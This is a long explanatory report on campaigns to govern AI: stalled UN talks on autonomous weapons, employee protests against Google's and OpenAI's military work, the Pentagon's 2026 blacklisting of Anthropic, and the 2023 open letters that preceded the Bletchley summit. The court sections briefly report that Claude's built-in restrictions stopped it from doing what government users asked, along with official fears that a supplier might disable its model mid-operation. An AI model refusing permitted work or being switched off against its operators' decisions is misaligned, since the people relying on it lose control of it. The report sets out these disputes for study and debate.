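Each change was a concession. A protocol to the CCW binds the states that accept it, whereas an instrument might be a set of voluntary guidelines. Negotiating means bargaining towards an agreement, but a state can help to elaborate a text for years without accepting that it should become an agreement. "By consensus" preserves the veto for the next round. Løvold writes for a newsletter of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, and had to rely partly on what delegates said in the corridors. However, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, confirmed the main point in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), saying that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and that the conference had settled on "elaborate".

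The majority conceded so much because it had little leverage. The expert group's mandate was about to expire, and a new one required consensus. Under the decision, the group will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and members will decide only after that whether it should be binding.

The Swiss government called this a "significant step forward", according to Jurist. It goes somewhat further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts must now write an instrument rather than only elements of one. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, spoke of a glass "half full or half empty" in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but In den Bosch had said in March that states would realistically miss that date, ThePrint reported.

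### Reasons for and against a treaty

The United States and Russia both say that the existing laws of war are enough. Those laws already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon. The American delegation in Geneva favoured voluntary norms, and US officials argued in earlier rounds that autonomy could make attacks more accurate and spare civilians. President Trump vowed in his 2025 National Security Strategy that America would dominate autonomous weapons, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Russia has added that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Delegates told Løvold that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations.

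Other states have their own reservations about a treaty. India has called a binding treaty premature, and it voted against the 2023 resolution before abstaining in 2024. China abstained in both years. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states abstained in 2024. Ukraine is at war with Russia and the others are near Russia, so they may fear giving up a weapon that Russia would keep. Critics of a ban also argue that compliance would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but autonomy depends partly on software, and a drone that waits for a human's approval may look exactly like one that does not.

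Supporters of a treaty reply that the laws of war assume a human who weighs up each attack and can answer for it. The law protects wounded soldiers who have stopped fighting, and supporters doubt that a machine can reliably tell them from active fighters. Their warning of an arms race also appears in the 2025 resolution, alongside concerns about a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of weapons to armed groups. The campaign now asks for more than the expert text contains, including a complete ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

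Both camps cite events on the battlefield, but the facts are disputed. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) states that armies are already deploying autonomous weapons, for example in Ukraine, and the press has linked such weapons to civilian deaths there. In August 2026, however, the UN and the International Committee of the Red Cross could not confirm that anyone had ever used them, according to Swissinfo. A person may still be approving an AI-guided drone's strikes. In the Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), Max Tegmark says that such weapons "are killing innocent civilians", which goes further than the public evidence supports. If he is right, a treaty is more urgent but also harder to get, because armies seldom give up weapons that have proved useful.

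### Landmines, blinding lasers and the campaign's strategy

The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer had predicted that the campaign would struggle. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2020), they argued that it had copied a strategy that worked against anti-personnel landmines and blinding laser weapons but did not suit autonomous weapons.

Landmines were definite objects of limited military value, and they had maimed great numbers of people, some of whom came to conferences and told diplomats what had happened to them. Blinding lasers seem a closer precedent for autonomous weapons, because states banned them in 1995, through the CCW's fourth protocol, before any army had used them widely. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites that ban as proof that early action works, but armies gave up very little. The protocol forbids only lasers specifically designed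 to blind people permanently, and armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs. The United States had renounced blinding lasers a few weeks before the conference that adopted the protocol.

Autonomy, by contrast, is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon. Armies expect a great deal from it, and in 2020 the campaign had no victims to present. Rosert and Sauer also thought that the campaign relied too heavily on the argument that machines can't tell soldiers from civilians, which weakens as the machines improve. They recommended putting more weight on the ethical objection that letting a machine decide whether a person dies violates human dignity, an objection that holds however good the sensors become. They also recommended demanding human control over particular functions instead of trying to outlaw a category of weapon.

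After November 2026, their forecast looks better than their remedy. Much of the debate moved in the direction they recommended. Growing numbers of states support prohibiting weapons that can't be used lawfully and regulating the rest, and human control is central to the expert text. States even agreed on a description of the weapons, which had seemed one of the hardest problems. None of this persuaded Russia or the United States to accept negotiations, and their delegations helped to remove the ethical language in September. The remaining difficulty is that powerful armies want these weapons, and no change of message can cure that. A campaign built on dignity from the start might have raised more opposition inside the United States, but nobody has tested that.

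### Negotiating without the major powers

Campaigners against landmines met the same obstacle in the 1990s. When the CCW produced only tighter limits on mines, Canada invited every willing state to negotiate a complete ban outside it, and 122 states signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. Norway led a similar process for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, and it produced a treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia, China and India joined neither treaty.

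Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could copy this, or ask the General Assembly to open negotiations by majority vote. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on a treaty regulating the arms trade, and within days the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3.

Under Article 8 of the CCW, a majority of members can also have the UN Secretary-General call a conference on a new protocol. Stop Killer Robots puts the threshold at 65 states, fewer than the 70 that had backed negotiations by September. But the article also requires such a conference to adopt protocols the way states adopted the convention itself, which was by consensus. A majority could therefore start negotiations and still face a veto at the end.

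The treaties made outside the CCW have achieved a lot without the major powers. Members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The treaty also made mines disreputable, and many countries that never joined stopped exporting them. But Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, and the United States has supplied Ukraine with mines and cluster munitions. Several European countries have recently left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia.

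Leaving out the major powers would probably do more harm in the case of autonomous weapons. The researchers argued in 2015 that a race becomes almost inevitable once *any* major power pushes ahead, and a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would leave those three free to do so. All three have joined the successful bans that the researchers cited as models, which cover chemical and biological weapons, nuclear weapons in space and blinding lasers. Stigma would also work less well, since outsiders can see a mine but can't easily see whether a human approved a drone's strike.

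A treaty signed only by willing countries could still do some good. It would bind most of the countries that might buy such weapons, set a standard for judging those that stay out, and complicate joint operations between members and non-members. Other countries could also join later. Whether such a treaty is worth more than a seat at talks with the major powers depends on how likely those talks are to produce anything, and their record since 2014 is discouraging.

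So far, governments have preferred to wait. After the failure of 2021, Fortune (2021) reported that some people saw the best opportunity in years for effective action, and campaigners considered a separate process, but none began. Bruun and colleagues found that in 2025 most states still thought the CCW was the best place to discuss the subject. After the 2026 conference, the Future of Life Institute urged frustrated states to "take the issue elsewhere". The new two-year mandate gives cautious states a reason to wait until the end of 2028.

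The campaign has reached the official agenda on the five-step scale and stayed there for over a decade. The 2019 principles fall just short of a public promise, because they restate duties that states already had. The evidence that campaigners helped is fairly strong, because "meaningful human control" began as one group's phrase and governments now use it in their own proposals, including a draft protocol that Argentina, the Philippines and twelve other states submitted in 2023. The evidence that the two open letters helped is weaker, since the talks had begun before either appeared. No binding rule exists, and no army is known to have given up an autonomous weapon because of the campaign, although some companies have refused military work under pressure from their employees.

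## Employees' letters against military uses

In the best-known case, thousands of Google employees asked the company in 2018 to stop helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage, and it agreed. In 2026, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI asked for limits on military AI, while the Pentagon was punishing a rival, Anthropic, for insisting on the same limits. Both employers signed contracts with the Pentagon anyway.

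### Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 because it was collecting more data than its analysts could use. According to the founding memorandum, quoted in The Washington Times (2018), the project aimed to turn this data into "actionable intelligence and insights at speed". Google supplied AI for analysing drone footage. The software did not fire weapons, but analysts could use its output when choosing targets.

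In March 2018, the news site Gizmodo revealed Google's role in a Pentagon AI project, as Gray recounts in *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (2018). By early April, more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018). "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war," they wrote. They asked Pichai to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build "warfare technology".

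Managers defended the contract at first. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, tried to reassure staff at a company-wide meeting, and Google described the work as "non-offensive". A spokesman said most people had signed the letter before the company could explain itself, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'The business of war'*. Nearly 4,000 of roughly 85,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen resigned. Gizmodo (2018) called these the first known mass resignations at Google over a business decision. One of those who left complained about how the company had treated people's concerns. The protesters also had support from academics, including Peter Asaro, who co-founded one of the groups in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

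In June 2018, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the following year. This was close to a reversal, since management gave the employees much of what they wanted within about two months of defending the contract. The press and the academics had added to the pressure, but they were mostly writing about the employees' protest. The concession was also cheap, as executives had told staff that the contract was worth only $9 million, although leaked emails showed that they expected it to grow.

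The employees ended Google's part in Maven, but other contractors took over the work. By March 2026, Maven combined satellite and drone images, radar and social media posts, and a commander could use it to choose a target, plan an attack and carry it out. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, cites an estimate that 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had once needed 2,000. Maven's AI models included Anthropic's Claude.

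### Google's pledges and their removal

A week after giving up the contract, Google published AI principles in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. This was less than the employees had asked for, since Google said it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training. Under a narrow reading, the pledge might even have allowed Maven, because Google had never accepted that Maven was weapons work. Still, the protest made the company wary of defence projects for several years, according to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

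Google removed both pledges from its principles in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave the company's reasons in a blog post. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They also wrote that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. They did not explain why this required dropping the promise on weapons. Google could have kept supporting national security in many ways without breaking that promise, as it had since 2018. But in the previous months several rivals had begun to seek military business, and the promise would have kept Google out of some of it.

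The pledges were only a voluntary commitment, and they had lasted less than seven years.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic had been more willing than Google to work with the military, and it had loosened its usual terms for national security customers. But its contracts still prohibited using Claude for what the court papers call "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from a court opinion. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War (the Trump administration's title for the defence secretary), told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept the wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

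In response, President Trump ordered all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label from laws that let the government exclude suppliers whose products could endanger its systems. He also declared that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The formal designation followed on 3 March, and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

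Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, set out the reasons in a memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic would not allow all lawful uses of Claude and could alter the model's built-in restrictions. He also cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the incident raised concerns that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding.

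### "We Will Not Be Divided"

While Anthropic was holding out, the Pentagon was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI. Employees of the two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for "domestic mass surveillance and autonomously killing people without human oversight" (Engadget, *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*). Early on, 175 of the signatories worked for Google and nearly 50 for OpenAI, according to The Decoder. More than 100 Google AI employees made similar demands in a separate letter to the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

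The signatories thought that the Pentagon was playing the companies off against each other. "They're trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in," they wrote, as quoted in TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. A company that refuses alone loses the contract to a competitor, and the military can still do what it planned. If every leading company refuses, the military has to accept limits or use weaker models. The employees hoped that each company would find it easier to refuse once it knew the others' positions. But they could speak only for themselves, and their signatures gave executives who wanted the contract no assurance that rival companies would refuse it.

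Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 900 people had signed by 10 March. Some employees of rival companies had also filed a court brief, in a personal capacity, supporting Anthropic.

### The contracts that OpenAI and Google signed

OpenAI had publicly supported Anthropic's two limits. It made its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against Anthropic. Employees protested, customers boycotted ChatGPT, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, left the company. Sam Altman apologised for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic" and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it.

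It's hard to say how much the employees and customers won. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Beatrice Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to contain some guarantee against certain kinds of mass domestic surveillance. But OpenAI has published only part of the contract, and other clauses may weaken the guarantee. The Center for AI Safety describes the contract as allowing "autonomous kill chains", in which software handles every step from choosing a target to attacking it.

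Google employees tried again on 27 April, when more than 560 of them published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified military work, as The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* reports. They wrote that AI systems "can centralize power" and "do make mistakes", according to Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026). Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed its deal with the Pentagon at four that afternoon.

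The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for any lawful government purpose. It names two uses, mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons that lack proper human supervision, and states that the models are "not intended for" either and "should not be used for" them. Legal experts told Nolan that these phrases do not legally bind the Pentagon. According to Bullock, Google must remove technical safeguards that block lawful uses. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, wrote, "I spent the last 2 months trying to prevent this." The number of signatures later rose to about a thousand, but Google told its staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military.

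### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic sued in March 2026. It had to bring two cases because the government had used two different laws against it, and only one appeals court may review decisions under the newer law.

Judge Rita Lin, in California, heard the first case and soon blocked the measures temporarily. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic. She found that officials had wanted to make a public example of the company for its "arrogance" in criticising the government and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its own model, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). The Pentagon remained free to stop buying Claude, but it could not turn a contract disagreement into a campaign to cut the company off from other customers, as Popular AI (2026) puts it in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

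Anthropic lost the second case, 2–1, in the federal appeals court in Washington on 25 September. That case concerned a 2018 law that defines supply chain risk more broadly, including the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that a supplier's motives are irrelevant under this law. It accepted that Anthropic meant well but noted that the company shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. The majority also rejected the free speech argument that had succeeded in California, because it thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI policy.

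Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" beside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts, not a company openly enforcing the limits in its contract.

The September ruling left that designation in force, despite Anthropic's victory in California. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the judges to agree to a rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. By late November the court had not announced a decision,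 and the two sides had not announced a settlement.

### What gives employees leverage

Employees can put pressure on a company because it needs their work and can't easily replace them. Training a leading AI model takes skills that few people have, and a researcher who resigns may take them to a competitor. A dozen resignations in 2018 did no direct harm to a company of Google's size, but its managers probably worried more about who might leave next and which graduates would stop applying. Protests also damage a company's reputation with customers, as OpenAI found in March 2026. Staff are more credible critics than outsiders because they know the technology and have something to lose by speaking up.

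The share of employees who join in also matters. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees joined the demand for Altman's return in 2023. The 4,000 Google employees who signed in 2018 were just under 5% of the workforce. The thousand or so who signed in 2026 were about 0.5% of a much larger workforce, although many of them worked on AI.

Part of the drop has to do with how Google now runs its internal communications. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company had closed many of its mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made organising harder. Google also never clearly told its staff about the 2026 negotiations. A DeepMind researcher said some colleagues had not heard of the contract or the letter against it.

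Layoffs make protest riskier. In early 2026, Meta was planning to cut about 20% of its staff, over 15,000 people, and the payments company Block cut 40%, according to the Center for AI Safety. Some of these companies attributed the cuts to AI, though critics suspect them of exaggerating its effect to please investors. Laura Nolan thinks employers now hope to replace engineers with AI. An engineer who believes this has less reason to expect a threat to resign to influence an employer. Leading AI researchers are in a better position because companies still compete for them.

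Rival suppliers also weaken employees, because managers can answer that a refusal would achieve nothing. Google had willing rivals in 2018 too, and they took over Maven. But by May 2026 OpenAI, xAI (Elon Musk's AI company), Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted terms similar to Google's, so Google could present its contract as normal for the industry. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026) reports that Google said it was proud to belong to "a broad consortium" of companies that serve national security.

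The biggest change, though, was probably the pressure from the government. When Google gave up Maven, it lost a small contract and some goodwill. In 2026 its executives had just watched the government try to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor in the country, and Google could argue that refusing the Pentagon's terms carried serious legal and business risks. A designation like Anthropic's could hurt a company far more than a staff letter, which might embarrass it and perhaps lead a few good researchers to leave. Even a much larger letter might have failed.

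Anthropic's chief executive had already decided to refuse when employees at other companies began to sign, which suggests that the views of a company's leaders matter more than the number of signatures.

### Who should decide on military uses?

Many people who dislike autonomous weapons still think company employees are the wrong people to stop them. In a democracy, voters choose the government that commands the armed forces. Nobody elected Google's engineers, and most of those at DeepMind in London can't vote in American elections. Officials may also know about threats that no engineer has heard of. The majority in Washington took this view, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the competing risks. Altman seemed to agree in March, when he criticised companies that turn away from democratic norms because they dislike whoever is in power.

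The government's lawyers said that hidden restrictions based on a company's moral views could endanger soldiers and civilians, according to the legal site Lawfare. They also said the military can't depend on a supplier that might withdraw at any time for "ideological" reasons, Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). At the time, officials were looking for ways to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model, against cyber threats, which made the company look less like a danger to national security.

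Defenders of the employees reply that declining to do a job is different from deciding policy. The Pentagon could buy AI elsewhere, and did so within hours. If the government may punish a supplier for saying no, suppliers no longer have a real choice. Henderson pointed out that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the same demand or risk the same label.

They can also point out that elected legislators have not settled these questions. A contract for "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, which has gaps. Legal experts told Beatrice Nolan that US agencies may buy personal data from brokers and analyse it with AI, which can amount to mass surveillance of Americans without breaking any statute. The treaty talks in Geneva have produced no binding rule on autonomous weapons. Where Congress has passed no law, such a contract leaves the decision to the executive branch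 alone. Some of the objections are technical. Anthropic did not think its models were reliable enough to attack targets without a human, and the DeepMind researcher said nobody had trained or tested Google's general-purpose models for such work.

The reply is convincing about refusals made before a contract is signed. It is weaker once soldiers depend on a system, because a supplier that changes its mind could then interfere with an operation that elected leaders have ordered. Clear terms agreed in advance would reduce that danger, and Anthropic's contract included its two limits. Some danger would remain because the Pentagon can't fully inspect how a new version of a model will behave. Every supplier's models have this problem, including those of companies that have agreed to all lawful uses. It is a good reason to test models and keep a second supplier ready, but a poor reason to punish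 Anthropic, which stated its limits openly.

The 2018 letter reached the "changed conduct" step of the five-step scale. There is strong evidence that the employees caused the change, but it happened only at Google and lasted only a few years. The 2026 letters got attention but achieved little else. OpenAI made a public promise to renegotiate, which may have led to better contract terms on surveillance, but customers had pressed for it too. AI company employees addressed their next large joint letter, in July 2026, to the US government instead of their employers, and asked it to help pace AI development.

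## The two open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. No leading company agreed. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction. It made no specific request, and the heads of three leading companies signed it. That November, 28 governments agreed to a declaration on AI's risks at a summit at Bletchley Park, near London. The organisers of the pause letter believe it helped bring about the summit, but the evidence linking the summit to the extinction statement is stronger.

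### A long letter and a short one

The pause letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model. The signatories quoted the Asilomar principle that people should plan for advanced AI with "commensurate care and resources", and complained that this was not happening. They wanted laboratories to spend the pause writing shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. They also wanted permanent measures, including legal liability for harm from AI and public money for safety research (reprinted in part in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*).

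The 22-word extinction statement begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, it was meant to make such concerns easier to voice and to show how many experts shared them. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, reports that Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, kept it short because "people might object to small details" in a longer text.

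| | Pause letter | Extinction statement |
|---|---|---|
| Published | March 2023 | 30 May 2023 |
| Request | No training of systems stronger than GPT-4 for at least six months | None beyond treating the risk as a global priority |
| AI company leaders who signed | Heads of two smaller firms, Stability AI and Conjecture | Heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Other signatories | Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Yoshua Bengio | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, environmentalist Bill McKibben |
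| Notably absent | Sam Altman, who criticised it | Musk, Wozniak and everyone at Meta |

Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 names on the pause letter when it came out, and the total later passed 30,000. The Future of Life Institute (2023) admitted that the text had leaked onto social media before the organisers were ready, and that pranksters had early on added the names of people who had not signed. The Center for AI Safety confirmed the signatories of its own letter by email or in person.

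Some people's circumstances had changed between March and May. Hinton still worked for Google in March and avoided criticising AI companies until he left. But the main difference was in what signing might require of the signer. Company leaders were willing to warn the public about their products but not to stop developing them. Meyer suspects that they liked the extinction statement because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next.

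### Why people signed the pause letter

For *Why They're Worried*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Struckman and Kupiec (2023) wrote to the first hundred signatories of the pause letter who had public email addresses and to nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They sent 143 emails, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 signatories. Almost none had signed with much hope of a six-month pause. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, another computer scientist, signed although he thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong.

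They signed because they thought AI was moving too fast and wanted other people to notice. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, hoped the letter would give "some cover" to companies that wanted to be cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, was thinking of governments: "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will".

The sample is small, and people who answer such an email may differ from those who ignore it. The students also questioned signatories after the letter came out, when companies were clearly not stopping, and some may have forgotten how hopeful they had been. But the psychologist Gary Marcus gave a similar account in public. He told U.S. senators in May 2023 that he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and had signed to draw attention to the problems, according to the transcript in *Senate Hearing 118-037*.

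### Why no company paused

A year after the letter, Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, acknowledged that the companies "have not paused" and had probably sped up. Meta released Llama 2 and Anthropic released Claude 2 within six months of the letter, as Hurst notes in *Six months ago experts called for a pause to AI experiments*. Neither model was as capable as GPT-4, so the pause would have allowed both releases. Google also kept training Gemini, its intended rival to GPT-4, which is clearer evidence that the letter failed. Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023.

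Competition is the usual explanation. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that the companies didn't want to destroy the world but didn't trust one another to stop. As with the Pentagon contracts, a company that held back alone would only lose ground to its rivals. The letter's threshold made a pause especially unattractive to OpenAI, because every other laboratory could have kept training until it caught up with GPT-4.

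Altman gave senators other reasons. He said that the important things were audits, safety standards and having testers try to make a model misbehave, and that he did not know what companies would do when the six months ended. CNN (2023) had quoted him as agreeing that more caution was important but doubting that the letter was "the optimal way to address it". Earlier in the hearing, he had used the competition argument against excessive regulation, warning that slowing American industry could help China or another country get ahead.

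Altman also told the senators that OpenAI had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, was not training a successor and had no plans to start within six months. If so, OpenAI was already close to observing the six-month pause the letter asked for. But it had set its own schedule and could change it, and the signatories wanted a pause that included every major laboratory and that outsiders could verify.

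### The letter in Congress

The organisers soon described their aim more broadly. In April 2023, Max Tegmark said that a key goal had been "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation", The Jerusalem Post reported. By September, Anthony Aguirre was calling the coming British summit the best hope of "slowing down" AI, which Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* describes as "a subtle reframing". On the letter's first anniversary, the Future of Life Institute's *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* (2024) celebrated a year of "unbelievable" progress and momentum. Aguirre listed President Biden's executive order on AI, the summit and the EU's AI Act. The letter had asked for regulation as well as a pause, so this was more than an excuse for failure.

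Hurst mentions two more specific results, a US Senate hearing that cited the letter and a formal reply from the European Parliament. Members of Congress did discuss the letter, but mostly to reject it. At a hearing on 30 March, General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, warned against a pause, according to MeriTalk. On 19 April, Senator Mike Rounds raised the letter to argue that stopping would be riskier than continuing, because rival countries would "leap ahead". The transcript of the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows that all three witnesses agreed with him. One of them, Shyam Sankar of the defence contractor Palantir, asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days".

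In the hearing with Altman and Marcus on 16 May, Senator Josh Hawley asked whether the signatories were right. Richard Blumenthal, the chair, compared a pause to "sticking our head in the sand", and Cory Booker said, "Nobody's pausing." The senators seemed more impressed by ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released the previous November. Marsha Blackburn had asked it whether Congress should regulate AI. Amy Klobuchar had asked it to write a tweet about queues at a polling station, and the tweet directed voters to an invented address.

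Jason Matheny, who opposed the pause as a witness in April, may have had more influence than the letter did. He ran the research organisation RAND and had worked in the White House, and he thought that a verifiable international pause was "close to impossible". He recommended using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry, to make companies report large training runs. Biden's executive order did this in October. The match is specific enough to count as evidence of his influence, although officials may have had the idea before Matheny proposed it in public.

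### The reply from Brussels

The letter had a better reception in Brussels. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) who were working on the AI Act published a reply. They rejected some of the letter's "more alarmist statements" but agreed with its "core message" that AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules for foundation models, the large models that developers adapt to many tasks. They also asked Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to convene a global summit.

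The reply proves that the letter reached the people writing the law, but not that they changed the law because of it. They wrote that "widespread public access to powerful AI" had led them to reconsider their work, which suggests they were responding to ChatGPT. EU governments had already agreed in December 2022, three months before the letter, that the Act should cover general-purpose AI. Mark Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, told Hurst that the institute had been lobbying for such rules since the Commission first proposed the Act. If the institute influenced the final text, its lobbying is at least as likely an explanation as its open letter.

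The twelve also did not get the summit they had asked for. Britain held a different one seven months later, and there is no sign that its organisers took the idea from Brussels.

### How Sunak came to hold a summit on frontier AI

On 29 March 2023, the day the pause letter made headlines, the British government published a white paper that promised light regulation and treated AI mainly as an economic opportunity. In June, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a summit on AI's dangers. A government document about his later work, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, calls him "the driving force" behind the summit.

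There is some direct evidence that the extinction statement influenced Sunak. TIME's *Ground zero for AI safety* describes a May meeting where he surprised the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic by turning from economic opportunities to risks. Two people who knew about the meeting told the magazine that he asked why the three had signed a declaration comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. He invited them to the summit, and each agreed to give his government access to models before release.

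The dates are a problem for this account, because Downing Street put the meeting on 24 May and the statement came out on 30 May. Sunak may have heard about the statement before it was published, since the signatures took time to collect, or TIME's sources may have confused two conversations. The evidence from October is firmer. In a speech a week before the summit, Sunak quoted the statement and attributed it to hundreds of leading experts. The Institute for Government reported that he also announced a new AI safety institute in the speech. The quotation shows that he used the statement to justify his actions, but not that he would have done less without it.

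He had other reasons to act. When he announced the summit, politicians were "only beginning" to work out how to respond to ChatGPT, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). He also wanted Britain to lead on something after leaving the EU, and he had advisers who took the risks seriously. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who held several government posts, knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally and was helping to design a government AI taskforce in the spring of 2023, according to TIME. Ministers had first announced a taskforce on foundation models in mid-March, before either open letter.

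The companies' access to Sunak also mattered. The three executives, none of whom had signed the pause letter, could have told him about the risks in private even without the statement. But signing it put their warning on record and gave him something to question them about.

The choice of "frontier AI" as the summit's subject may also reflect the companies' influence. The phrase means the most capable general models at a given time, and Axios notes that OpenAI, Meta and regulators typically used it to distinguish those models from less capable ones. The pause letter's title refers instead to "giant AI experiments". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) confirms that officials consulted frontier AI companies "extensively". But the government also had a diplomatic reason for the narrow subject. Other international groups already discussed AI in general, and most of them excluded China,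 as CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* explains.

### What the Bletchley summit produced

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. Sunak said its achievements would "tip the balance in favor of humanity" (Kinnard, 2023, Associated Press). *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* (Gill, 2023) lists more modest results: the declaration, a British institute to test models, an international scientific report, an agreement between companies and some governments on testing, and plans for more summits. Gill thought this was close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier.

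In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 governments, including the United States and China, recognised that frontier AI could cause serious harm and committed to cooperating on its safety. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, defends the summit in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* but calls the declaration thin on detail. The declaration had no legal force and no means of checking whether anyone kept to it. By 2026 it mattered mainly as a precedent, because later summits had produced their own declarations with different priorities and signatories.

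The AI Safety Institute has lasted better. It grew out of the taskforce and kept its chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, according to IET. Its staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025. Companies let them do this voluntarily. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

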